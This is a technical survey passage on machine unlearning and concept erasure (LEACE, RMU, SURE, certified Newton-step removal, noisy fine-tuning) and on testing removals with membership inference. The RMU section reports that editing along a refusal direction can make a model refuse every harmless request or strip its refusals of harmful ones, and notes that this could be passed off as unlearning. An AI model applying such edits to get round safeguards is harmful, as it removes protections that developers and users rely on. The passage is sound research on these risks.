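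New classifiers could still predict the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the leak can't be explained by the encoder having cleaned only those tweets. Rare words may account for part of the leak. The tweets that nearly all new classifiers labelled correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which they disagreed. When a word appears only a few times in training, the adversary's reversed gradient has few chances to change how the encoder represents it.

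A small leak was tolerable in Ganin and Lempitsky's original application, since it would only somewhat reduce their network's accuracy on photographs. But someone who has promised to remove an attribute has to train new classifiers after the encoder is final to check for leaks, preferably using several kinds of classifier and unseen data.

### Gradient reversal for deleting data

*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient reversal to delete training examples from an image classifier. The method, SURE, trains an adversary to distinguish images in the forget set from validation images that the classifier was not trained on. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, while ordinary training on the retain set maintains the classifier's accuracy. If this works, the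 encoder represents the forgotten images as it would represent new ones.

This gets around the missing targets problem of gradient ascent. SURE uses the validation images as a reference for how the network treats unseen data, and the pressure on the encoder fades as the forget set becomes harder to tell apart from them. However, the validation images must closely resemble the forget set. If one set were holiday snapshots and the other studio portraits, the adversary could separate them by style, and the encoder would learn to hide the style instead of its memory of the forget set.

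Sepahvand and colleagues compared each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's. On the forgotten images, the average gap was 1.0 percentage point for SURE, 2 for SCRUB and 3.0 for a method that drives many weights to zero. The spread for SCRUB was about 2.5 points, so its larger gap than SURE's may be due to chance. On test images, the gap was 0.34 points for SURE and 1.26 for SCRUB.

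They tested whether a separate nearest-neighbour classifier could distinguish forgotten images from test images by their activations, rather than relying on the training-time adversary as evidence. SURE was less vulnerable to this attack than some of the other methods. Elazar and Goldberg's results show why this kind of check is needed, although it tests only one more classifier.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, one token at a time. The method trains an adversary to distinguish toxic continuations of a prompt from harmless ones, and trains the model to make their activations indistinguishable. A second loss keeps the model's behaviour on harmless continuations close to the original model's.

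### Erasing a concept with a proof

For linear classifiers, a formula can take the place of training against an adversary. It rests on the equal-averages condition proved in *LEACE* (Belrose et al.). Half of the proof uses the fact that the usual training losses are convex, so a classifier's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's average score. For a linear classifier, that average score is the score of the group's average activations. If all groups have the same average activations, the classifier can do no better than give every example that one score.

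An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance, among all erasers that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant. For activations x with average μ, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. With two classes there is at most one direction to remove, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. If d is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula becomes

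r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Suppose a layer has two activations, and a dataset contains the biographies of two men and two women. The averages are (1, 0) for the men and (−1, 0) for the women, so gender shows only in the first activation. The simplest remedy is to set that activation to zero, but LEACE does something gentler:

| Biography | Original | First activation set to zero | LEACE |
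| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man 2 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Woman 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman 2 | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods equalise the averages, but setting the first activation to zero gives a mean squared change of 2, while LEACE gives only 1. The first activation holds gender plus a copy of the second, and LEACE removes only the gender.

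Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the erasure, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, predicted gender no better than chance. Accuracy in predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was about a hundred times faster than an earlier method that trains an eraser against an adversary.

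Removing gender from the activations did not make the profession classifier fair. The erasure reduced the gap between the rates at which it recognised men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, on a combined measure over all professions. But the gap rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the erased activations. A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over all biographies, but the averages for male and female surgeons, for example, can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this global condition from a stricter one that must hold within each category of the task.

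The proof also depends on the measure used to score the classifier. Suppose a linear score is −1, −1 and 2 for three men and 0 for each of three women. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the score. But a rule that labels everyone below −0.5 a man and everyone else a woman gets five of the six right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* raises this problem for AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. A tester should try ranking and simple cut-offs as well as ordinary trained probes.

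Erasing a concept that a model relies on can make its predictions much worse. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Predicting from word frequency alone would give a loss of 2.90, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over that baseline.

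LEACE corrects activations as they pass through the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model can skip the correction. It suits an organisation that runs the model itself and does not want the model's decisions to depend on a concept, but it does not help someone who has to delete data from weights they intend to publish. Non-linear classifiers may also recover the concept, and erasers built to stop one kind of non-linear classifier have generalised poorly to other kinds.

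### Sending activations in a random direction

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge usually has sample texts rather than a single concept to erase. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, which trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it reads such texts. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security, on which guessing scores 25%.

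RMU first picks a random direction u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for text x, and h₀(x) the same activations in the original model. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes it, the loss for a hazardous text x_F and an ordinary text x_R is

‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + β‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

The first term moves the activations on hazardous text towards the point cu, where c sets the point's distance from the origin. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were, and β sets its weight. Training minimizes this loss by ordinary gradient descent. The first term falls to zero once the hazardous activations reach cu, so RMU avoids the runaway growth of gradient ascent.

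The gradient changes only selected layers at or before the chosen layer. Later layers keep their weights, including whatever they have learned about the hazardous subject, but their input no longer helps the model retrieve it.

The direction has to stay fixed. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, tested a close variant that adds the vector to the original activations instead of replacing them. With one fixed random direction, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new direction at every step, the pushes cancelled out and accuracy was still 53.1%. The distance c also matters, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts c to the size of the activations on the hazardous text.

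A random direction is unlikely to mean anything to the model. Huu-Tien and colleagues prove that in a layer with d activations, a random direction's overlap with any given concept direction is at most ε with a probability of at least

1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

With 4,096 activations, the overlap is below 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time. They then asked what happens if the direction does mean something. They trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model, and used the direction it had learned as the target for unlearning. These are the results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights:

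| Direction | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | WMDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 3.8% | 63.8% | 58.7% |
| Random | 4.8% | 62.7% | 34.0% |
| Refusal | 100% | 62.5% | 31.8% |

The model in the last row refuses every harmless request in the test, but the two scores people usually report for this kind of unlearning don't reflect this. Its WMDP accuracy is slightly lower than with a random direction, and its MMLU accuracy is almost the same. The reverse edit, which removes the part of the activations along the refusal direction, cut refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9% and reduced MMLU accuracy to 55.1%. Other directions made models more truthful, changed how they judged the sentiment of film reviews, or led them to respond to a country's name with its capital.

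Huu-Tien and colleagues say that a developer could choose a direction that makes the unlearned model more truthful, but someone with worse intentions could choose one that weakens the model's safeguards and call it unlearning.

They report that random directions had little effect on these behaviours, but one of their runs was an exception. A random direction left a 7-billion-weight Mistral model unable to label 93.2% of positive film reviews as positive or negative, though the original model always gave one of those answers. MMLU accuracy in that run fell by only 8.3 points. A developer who uses RMU should therefore test everyday tasks and refusals separately, whichever direction they choose.

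Huu-Tien and colleagues also concede that their edits may only suppress the knowledge, and the jailbreaks that work on RMU models support that reading.

### Matching the method to the target

A task vector suits a behaviour that someone can demonstrate with examples, such as toxic writing. LEACE suits a concept that an organisation wants its own system to ignore. Layer negation and SURE are for deleting training data, while RMU is for knowledge that a developer can illustrate but not list in full. Only LEACE has a proof that applies directly to a real network's activations, and the proof covers linear classifiers at the treated layer. None of these methods proves that a particular person's data is gone from the weights.

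*RepSelect* suggests that brief fine-tuning easily restores what existing methods remove from language models partly because those methods act on representations that the forgotten and retained data share. Editing these shared representations also disturbs the model's general abilities.

| Method | What it targets | Data needed | Guarantee | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-vector negation | A learned direction across the weights | Examples of the unwanted behaviour, and validation data for choosing λ | Proof only for simplified tasks | Some of the ability remains, and related tasks suffer |
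| Layer negation | One layer's weights, then the rest through fine-tuning | The retain set | None for deletion | The model still recognises forgotten data, or the saving is small |
| Gradient reversal | The encoder's activations | Inputs labelled with the concept, or the forget set and similar unseen data, plus data for the main task | None | A new classifier still reads the information |
| LEACE | Activations at the treated layers | Inputs labelled with the concept | No linear classifier beats a constant answer on a convex loss | Non-linear classifiers or differences within subgroups reveal the concept |
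| RMU | Activations on hazardous text | Samples of hazardous and ordinary text | None | The weights keep the knowledge, and behaviour changes elsewhere |

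## Obtaining a mathematical guarantee

It is easiest to prove that a model's weights no longer contain information from particular examples when the loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Retraining without those examples then leads to a single set of weights, which a removal procedure can be designed to approximate. Linear models such as least-squares and logistic regression have convex losses, but deep networks do not, and the guarantees available for deep networks reduce accuracy much more.

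### Gradient ascent, rescaled

Guo and colleagues start from a linear model trained by minimising

L(w) = ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w) + (λn/2)‖w‖²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and λ sets the strength of the regularization. Training ends at the bottom of the bowl, w*, where the gradient of L is zero. If someone deletes the last example, its loss and its share of the regularization drop out of the sum. The gradient of the remaining loss at w* is therefore −Δ, where

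Δ = ∇ℓₙ(w*) + λw*

The bottom of the bowl has moved, and w* now lies on the slope. Newton's method estimates the new bottom from the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The curvature of the remaining loss is a square table of numbers, H, with a row and a column for every weight. If it stayed constant, the new bottom would be at

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Apart from the λw* term, this is gradient ascent on the deleted example, with the inverse curvature H⁻¹ in place of the step size η. The step is shorter in directions where the retained data constrain the weights more tightly.

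Suppose a model has two weights, no regularization and a loss of half the squared error. It keeps one example with input (2, 0) and target 2, and another with input (0, 1) and target 0. It has to forget a third, with input (1, 1) and target 10. Training on all three gives the weights (2, 4), and retraining on the first two gives (1, 0).

At (2, 4), the model predicts 6 for the third example, so the gradient of that example's loss is (−4, −4). The remaining loss has curvature 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The Newton step is therefore (−4/4, −4/1) = (−1, −4), which leads exactly to (1, 0). Plain gradient ascent changes both weights by the same amount, so it can't reach (1, 0) with any step size.

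For least-squares regression, the Newton step is exact because squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so Guo and colleagues get certified removal with ε = 0 and no noise. The step size of 1/3 that worked on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 also gave a Newton step, because the loss on the three retained numbers has a curvature of 3.

### The leftover gradient

The curvature of logistic regression changes as the weights move. A Newton step uses the curvature at its starting point, so it stops a little way from the new bottom, where some gradient is left over. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of this leftover is at most

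4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

C is the largest possible gradient for one example, and γ limits how fast the curvature can change. For logistic regression on inputs of length 1 or less, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With λ = 0.01 and 10,001 examples, the bound is 1. Ten times as much data would reduce it to about 0.1, while halving λ would quadruple it.

Even a tiny leftover can reveal a deletion. A retrained model has a gradient of exactly zero on the retained data, so anyone who holds those data can calculate the gradient at the unlearned weights, and a non-zero result shows that something was deleted. The direction of the leftover can also help identify the deleted example, because it depends on the step that removed it. An observer with a list of candidate examples could calculate the leftover that each would have caused and look for a match.

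To hide the leftover gradient u, Guo and colleagues draw a random vector b before training and add the term b · w to the training loss. The gradient of this term is b, so the ordinary loss has a gradient of −b at the trained weights instead of zero. The same is true of a retrained model, which has its own random b. After a deletion, the observer finds u − b. To detect the deletion, the observer must tell a random vector from one shifted by u, which is hard if the spread of b is large compared with u.

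If r is the bound on the leftover, Gaussian noise gives an (ε, δ) certificate when its standard deviation in each coordinate is

σ = r√(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / ε

With r = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.4 in each coordinate. For a model with 784 weights, one for each pixel of a small image, the noise vector has a length of about 123. The regularization gives the loss a curvature of at least λn, or about 100, so the noise can shift the trained weights by roughly 1.2 at most. This shift is present from the day the model is trained, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

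### A budget for deletions

The leftovers from successive deletions add up, and the certificate holds only while their total stays within what the noise can hide. In the example above, that limit is 1, and the first deletion reaches it. A hundred deletions would need noise of about 440 per coordinate.

In practice, Guo and colleagues calculate a much tighter bound from the actual data:

r ≤ γ × ‖X‖ × ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ × ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖

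X is the table of retained inputs, and ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector of length 1. On a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one, so the same amount of noise was enough for far more deletions. The bound was still well above the true leftover. Deleting oddly shaped digits used up more of the budget than deleting typical ones, because the odd ones had changed the model more.

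Deleting several examples in one step is faster, but the worst-case bound grows with the square of their number because the procedure measures the curvature only once. Deleting ten examples one at a time uses 10 units of the budget, while deleting all ten at once uses about 100. When the budget runs out, the owner has to retrain with fresh noise.

A large budget also costs accuracy. On a million photographs of scenes, a model that could handle more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 scored 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. But deletion was fast:

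| Task | Time for a removal | Time to retrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Scenes | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Film reviews | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| House numbers | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

Three of these models are deep networks with a certified last layer. For scenes and film reviews, the earlier layers came from a network trained on other, public data. Only the last layer was trained on data that someone might ask to delete, so a certificate for that layer covered the whole model. For house numbers, Guo and colleagues trained the earlier layers with differential privacy and added their ε to the last layer's. With a total ε of about 0.1, the model scored 71.2%, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy scored 22.7%.

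The method can't simply be extended to all the layers. A network with a million weights would need a curvature table with a trillion entries, and its loss is not convex.

### When one Newton step falls short

The worst-case bound shrinks as examples are added, but many models have about as many weights as examples. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, study what happens when both numbers grow in proportion. They find that one Newton step isn't reliable in this setting, even for a single deleted example. Hiding the remaining error takes so much noise that a gap persists between the model's predictions and the retrained model's, however large the dataset. With a second step, the gap vanishes as the dataset grows. Their analysis uses Laplace noise and a definition with no δ, and it allows a small chance that the guarantee fails because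 the dataset is atypical.

Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, take several Newton steps, each damped so that it can't overshoot when the retrained model is far away. They add less noise in directions where the retained inputs vary a lot and a small change in the weights would alter many predictions. Their proof covers logistic regression and similar linear models. They also show that some deletions are easy because the original and retrained models are close together, which happens when the deleted share of the data is small, the regularization is strong, or the retrained model already predicts the deleted examples well.

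A Newton certificate assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. If training stopped early, the remaining gradient counts as part of the leftover. Benarroch and colleagues measured this effect in a linear model that estimates depth in photographs of rooms. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which guarantees nothing. It became competitive only after at least 5,000 steps.

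Their own method doesn't need training to finish. It follows each example's influence through training and fits the noise to the example being deleted. In the simplest version, training itself is free of noise, and the system keeps one number N for each example, updated at every step:

N ← cN + η‖∇ℓ‖

The last term is how far the example moves the weights at that step. The factor c is at most 1 because a training step on a convex loss brings two nearby models closer together, or at least doesn't move them farther apart. N is therefore an upper bound on the distance between the model and one trained without the example. When a deletion request arrives, the method takes further training steps on the retained data, with noise in proportion to N. If no request arrives, the method adds no noise to the model.

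The room-depth experiment used a version with noisy training. For the median example, the fitted noise was 11 times smaller than the level needed to cover every example in the dataset. At ε = 0.1, the model's typical error was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the examples tested, compared with 4.5 metres when every example got the same noise level. An error of 3 metres makes a depth estimate useless indoors, so a strict certificate still left the model too inaccurate to be useful for the harder examples. The fitted noise level also reveals a little about the deleted example, and the certificate doesn't cover this leak unless it is accounted for separately. Extending the method to deep networks is an open problem.

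### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

A deep network's loss has many low points, and its curvature can be zero or negative, so a Newton step may lead almost anywhere. Koloskova and colleagues use neither curvature nor gradient ascent. They fine-tune the model on retained data alone and add noise at every step:

w₀ = clip(w, C₀)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η clip(gₜ, C₁) + ξₜ

Clipping a vector to length C means shrinking it to that length if it is longer. Here gₜ is the gradient on a batch of retained data, and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight.

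The proof compares a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a retrained model. Clipping leaves the two starting points at most 2C₀ apart. Each later step can add at most 2ηC₁ to the gap, because it subtracts two gradients no longer than C₁. This is true for any loss, which is why the proof doesn't need convexity. The noise then has to hide whatever gap is possible after T steps, which requires

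σ² = [9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)] × (C₀ + C₁ηT)²

Koloskova and colleagues suggest a step size of η = C₀/(C₁T), which makes the last bracket 2C₀. With C₀ = 1, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives σ² = 36 × 11.5/1,000, so σ is about 0.64.

Each step adds this noise to every weight. In a model with a million weights, the resulting noise vector has a length of about 640, whereas the clipped weight vector has a length of at most 1 and a gradient update has a length of at most 0.001. Using more steps doesn't help much, because the noise in each step shrinks but the total stays the same.

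The real figures are less extreme because Koloskova and colleagues have a more complicated formula that requires less noise, and they can also shrink the weights at every step to stop the noise from building up. Even so, in one run on a network with 20,000 weights, the noise was larger than the weights themselves. It was 0.25 per weight, which gives a length of about 35 per step, and the weights had been clipped to a length of 20. Accuracy fell almost to zero within 30 steps.

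The model then recovered through ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, without clipping or noise. This step can't weaken the certificate because it never uses the forget set. To reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after deleting a random tenth of the data, the whole procedure took 10 passes over the data, compared with 18 for retraining. To reach 50%, it took 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining.

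These are low accuracies for CIFAR-10, and the saving shrank as the target rose. Koloskova and colleagues also tried a stronger model, which added three new layers to a ResNet-18 trained on public images. They applied unlearning only to the new layers, but the certificate covers the whole model because the ResNet-18 was public and stayed unchanged. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, unlearning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. They acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows.

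### Adding noise one block at a time

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) ran noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with several million weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also show mathematically that this kind of proof requires a minimum amount of noise in each step, however many steps there are, though a different proof might require less.

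Their remedy is to divide the weights into blocks, usually along randomly chosen directions, and treat one block at a time while freezing the rest. The noise in each treated direction is as large as before, but fewer directions receive it at once. With four equal blocks, the noise vector in each step is half as long, because its length grows with the square root of the number of directions. Each step therefore damages the model less, and ordinary fine-tuning at the end repairs more of the damage. Every block must be treated, since traces of the forget set may be anywhere in the weights.

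Dolgova and Stich also drop the clipping of the original model. Clipping prepares the proof for any two starting points within the radius C₀, but the original and retrained models are usually much closer together than that. They replace this worst case with an estimate of the actual distance, which allows much less noise. These are their results for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10:

| ε | Blocks | Lowest accuracy during the noisy steps | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
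| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2 | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 30 | 4 | 20.6% | 89.3% |
| 50 | 2 | 37.6% | 89.7% |
| 50 | 4 | 41.7% | 89.9% |

The blocks separately improved accuracy when Dolgova and Stich deleted every image of one digit from a network that reads handwriting. With the estimated distance and an ε of 75 in both versions of the method, test accuracy was 88.1% with blocks and 14.2% without them. The retrained model scored 89.3%.

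But these values of ε are far too high to protect anyone. At ε = 30, the evidence in the weights could multiply an observer's odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The listed ε for a ResNet-18 is 165,000. The experiments show that the model can still work after the procedure, but they don't show this for an ε small enough to make the certificate useful.

The certificate also depends on the estimated distance, which comes from ten pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair have the same random seed and data order, but one replaces the deleted examples with retained ones. If the estimate turns out to be too low, the owner can recalculate the certificate without repeating the unlearning, though doubling the distance quadruples the main part of ε. Because all those runs take far more compute than a single retraining, and a new kind of request requires a new estimate, the method makes sense only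 for an owner who expects many similar requests.

### Why a guarantee from any starting point is slow

Dolgova and Stich have a more general argument for giving up worst-case guarantees. Suppose a procedure runs for a fixed number of steps, uses only retained data, and provably gives nearly indistinguishable results from any starting weights. Suppose also that it produces an accurate model 99% of the time when it starts from the trained model.

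If the procedure starts from random weights instead, the guarantee implies that its chance of failure can rise from 1% to at most about e^ε × 1%, which is 2.7% when ε is 1. So it also turns random weights into an accurate model 97% of the time using only retained data, which means it is a way to retrain. If it took a tenth of the steps that retraining needs, that would contradict the assumption about how many steps retraining needs.

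If a guarantee holds from every starting point, the result must reveal little about where the run began. A good result from the trained model therefore can't depend much on what that model had learned, so a method with this guarantee can't be both highly accurate and much faster than the fastest retraining.

Dolgova and Stich don't present this as a strict impossibility. Retraining to succeed 97% of the time might be much quicker than retraining to succeed 99% of the time, although that seems unlikely. The argument also gives no useful bound when ε is large, since e³⁰ × 1% is far above 100%, and it doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses its number of steps by looking at the weights. The argument is compatible with the modest savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured.

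The solution is a guarantee based on the actual distance between the original and retrained models, which can be proved instead of estimated when the loss is convex. In *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that assuming the largest possible starting distance gave a guarantee with no advantage over retraining. They obtained a much smaller distance by tracking how far apart one example can push two training runs. With small batches of data, their method matched the usefulness of earlier certified gradient methods with 2% as many gradient computations.

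Speed is also the only thing a strict certificate can be expected to improve. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, study the best accuracy that any certified method can reach, whatever its running time. If a model with d weights was trained on n examples and has to forget up to m of them, the smallest achievable excess error is roughly

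1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d + 2))

The exponential factor is 1 for retraining. For the best possible method, it is 0.998 with 1,000 weights and ε = 1, so that method is hardly more accurate than retraining. It becomes clearly better only when ε exceeds the number of weights, and the certificate no longer gives a meaningful guarantee at that point.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Another approach starts from weights that the forget set has had less time to influence. In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, K steps before the end of training. When a deletion request arrives, they return to that checkpoint, take K steps on the retain set alone, and add Gaussian noise once at the end. Rewinding to the beginning is the same as retraining and needs no noise.

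For a shorter rewind, the noise depends on how far the forget set could have pushed training off course. That is at most proportional to

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] × (1 + ηL)^K

T is the total number of training steps, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. In the formula, any difference between two runs can grow at every step, because the loss isn't convex and nothing guarantees that the runs will move closer again. Suppose ηL is 0.01, T is 1,000 and the forget set is a tiny part of the data. Rewinding half of the training then reduces the noise by less than 1%, and rewinding nine tenths reduces it by only about 37%, so most of the benefit comes when the rewind is nearly a full retraining.

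If nobody saved a checkpoint, Mu and Klabjan recover one by running training backwards. An ordinary flipped step doesn't undo a training step because it uses the gradient at the wrong place. The toy weight with the loss (w − 3)² moved from 1 to 1.4, and a flipped step took it back to only 1.08. The correct step uses the gradient at the earlier weight, which is unknown, so it has to be found by solving an equation:

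w = 1.4 + 0.1 × 2(w − 3)

The solution is w = 1, where the step began. When the step size is below 1/L, the equation always has one solution, even for a network. But reversing the steps this way works only if training used plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and most networks are trained on small batches. It also undoes the training on all the data, so the model has to learn the retain set again.

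Mu and Klabjan tested rewinding on a network that classifies celebrities' faces as male or female. They removed a few celebrities and added noise of 0.01 per weight. After a 74% rewind, the model's score on the removed people fell from 0.999 to 0.900, where guessing would score 0.5. Retraining gave 0.946. The noise also lowered the score on ordinary test images, from 0.984 to 0.953, so the larger drop doesn't mean that rewinding deleted more than retraining did. They estimated L and the largest gradient by sampling, so an ε calculated from these estimates is only as reliable as they are.

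### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the training examples on a list. The reference model still contains everything learned from the retained data, so even a certificate with ε = 0 doesn't show that a fact or a skill is gone. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their problem from removing topics such as Harry Potter from language models, where methods usually have no formal guarantee. The proof for LEACE doesn't guarantee such removal either, since it concerns only what a linear classifier can extract from the activations.

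Plain gradient ascent on a deep network does not come with a certificate. A proof would need an upper bound on the distance between the model after ascent and the retrained model, and enough noise to hide a difference of that size. Ascent provides neither, and the theorem for two-layer networks gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate.

Clipping a model's weights to a length of 1 and then adding enough noise gives the same certificate whether or not the model has first undergone gradient ascent. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight needs a standard deviation of about 9.7.

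## Comparing the result with a retrained model

Most removals from deep networks lack a useful certificate, so someone has to check them by experiment against a retrained model. Full retraining makes sense mainly as a one-off trial of a procedure that will later handle many requests. A trial takes less compute if it uses a smaller network or a short round of fine-tuning on a public model. Success in this smaller trial supports the procedure but doesn't prove that a particular removal from the large model worked.

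### Accuracy, with the retrained model as the target

The cheapest test compares accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and test data. The best score on the forget set is the one closest to the retrained model's, not the lowest. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, made this comparison on CIFAR-10, in experiments that included images that networks tend to memorise:

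| Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images | Easily memorised retained images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 59.5% | 99.8% | 90.7% | 96.2% |
| Sparsity | 57.5% | 94.8% | 88.4% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 65.0% | 97.6% | 89.6% | 70.1% |
| Ascent, then training on the retain set | 66.6% | 94.4% | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| Ascent with descent | 81.0% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The sparsity method deletes the smallest weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set. On the forgotten images, its results are the closest to those of retraining, and on test images it is only about two points behind. But it gets fewer than half of the easily memorised retained images right, while retraining gets nearly all of them. In a real system, these could be the records of unusual customers who never asked for a deletion. Such images are too few to change the overall retain score much, so a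 tester should report accuracy on them separately.

### Membership inference

Membership inference directly tests what an observer could infer about one person, which accuracy does little to measure. After a removal, the tester tries to distinguish deleted examples from ones that were never in the training data. If the tester does no better than chance, either the removal worked or the test was weak.

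A test that applies the same cutoff to every example is weak. Suppose models that never saw a certain blurred photo of a dog give the right answer a probability of about 0.27, while models that saw it and then unlearned it give 0.73. For a clear photo of a dog, both kinds of model give about 0.95. Any cutoff low enough to flag the blurred photo would also flag clear photos that were never in the training data. A test fitted to the blurred photo alone would flag 0.73 as suspicious.

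Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built such a test, U-LiRA. The tester trains many shadow models, which are practice models with known training data. Some learn the example and then unlearn it, and others never see it. The tester converts each model's probability p for the right answer into a score, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. If the model under test has a score of s, the estimated probability that it once learned the example is

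N₁(s) / (N₁(s) + N₀(s))

where N₁ is the height of the curve for models that unlearned the example and N₀ the height for those that never saw it. For the blurred photo, the curves have their centres at 1 and −1. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1 gives a probability of 88%.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network. Against SCRUB and a sparsity method, the best one-cutoff test was right less than 55% of the time. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Both tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the one-cutoff test, which needs less compute, may be good enough for choosing a method, but it overstates how well the methods protect people.

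The result also depends on which examples are tested. Most random images are easy to protect because networks hardly memorise them. Naderloui and colleagues mixed easily memorised images with ordinary ones in the forget set and tested only the memorised ones. After ascent followed by training on the retain set, their test identified 22.75% of the deleted images while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones. With random images, it identified 7%. The researchers suspect that averaging gradients over a batch leaves too small a correction for the images the network has memorised most strongly. In the same mixed setting, the test identified only 8.5% after SCRUB, although the two methods' accuracy on the forget set differed from a retrained model's by about the same amount.

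The share of deleted records a tester catches at a low false-alarm rate is more informative than average accuracy. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 deleted and 1,000 unseen records, and flags 100 of the deleted ones and 10 of the unseen ones. Overall accuracy is only 54.5%, close to guessing, but 91% of the flagged records really were deleted. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, use this kind of measure for medical and financial records. They also find that an attack's success depends heavily on the measure and on what the attacker knows, so running several attacks is safer.

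A test can also appear to work because the forgotten and unseen data differ in some way unrelated to training. If the forgotten photos are darker than the unseen ones, a rule that labels dark photos as deleted will seem to work even on a retrained model, which saw neither group. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this bias with the SWAP test. The tester exchanges the roles of the two groups, which must be the same size, repeats the training and unlearning, and averages the two results. For a retrained model, the rule does as much worse than chance after the swap as it did better before, so its average advantage is exactly zero.

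Even a good membership test doesn't measure how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one. Naderloui and colleagues therefore ran a separate test to distinguish an unlearned model's output on a deleted image from a retrained model's output on an image it never saw. For the sparsity method, the membership test was right 54.4% of the time and the retraining test 81.1%. The membership test thus mostly fails to identify which images were deleted, but the unlearned model is easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

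### Forgetting too much

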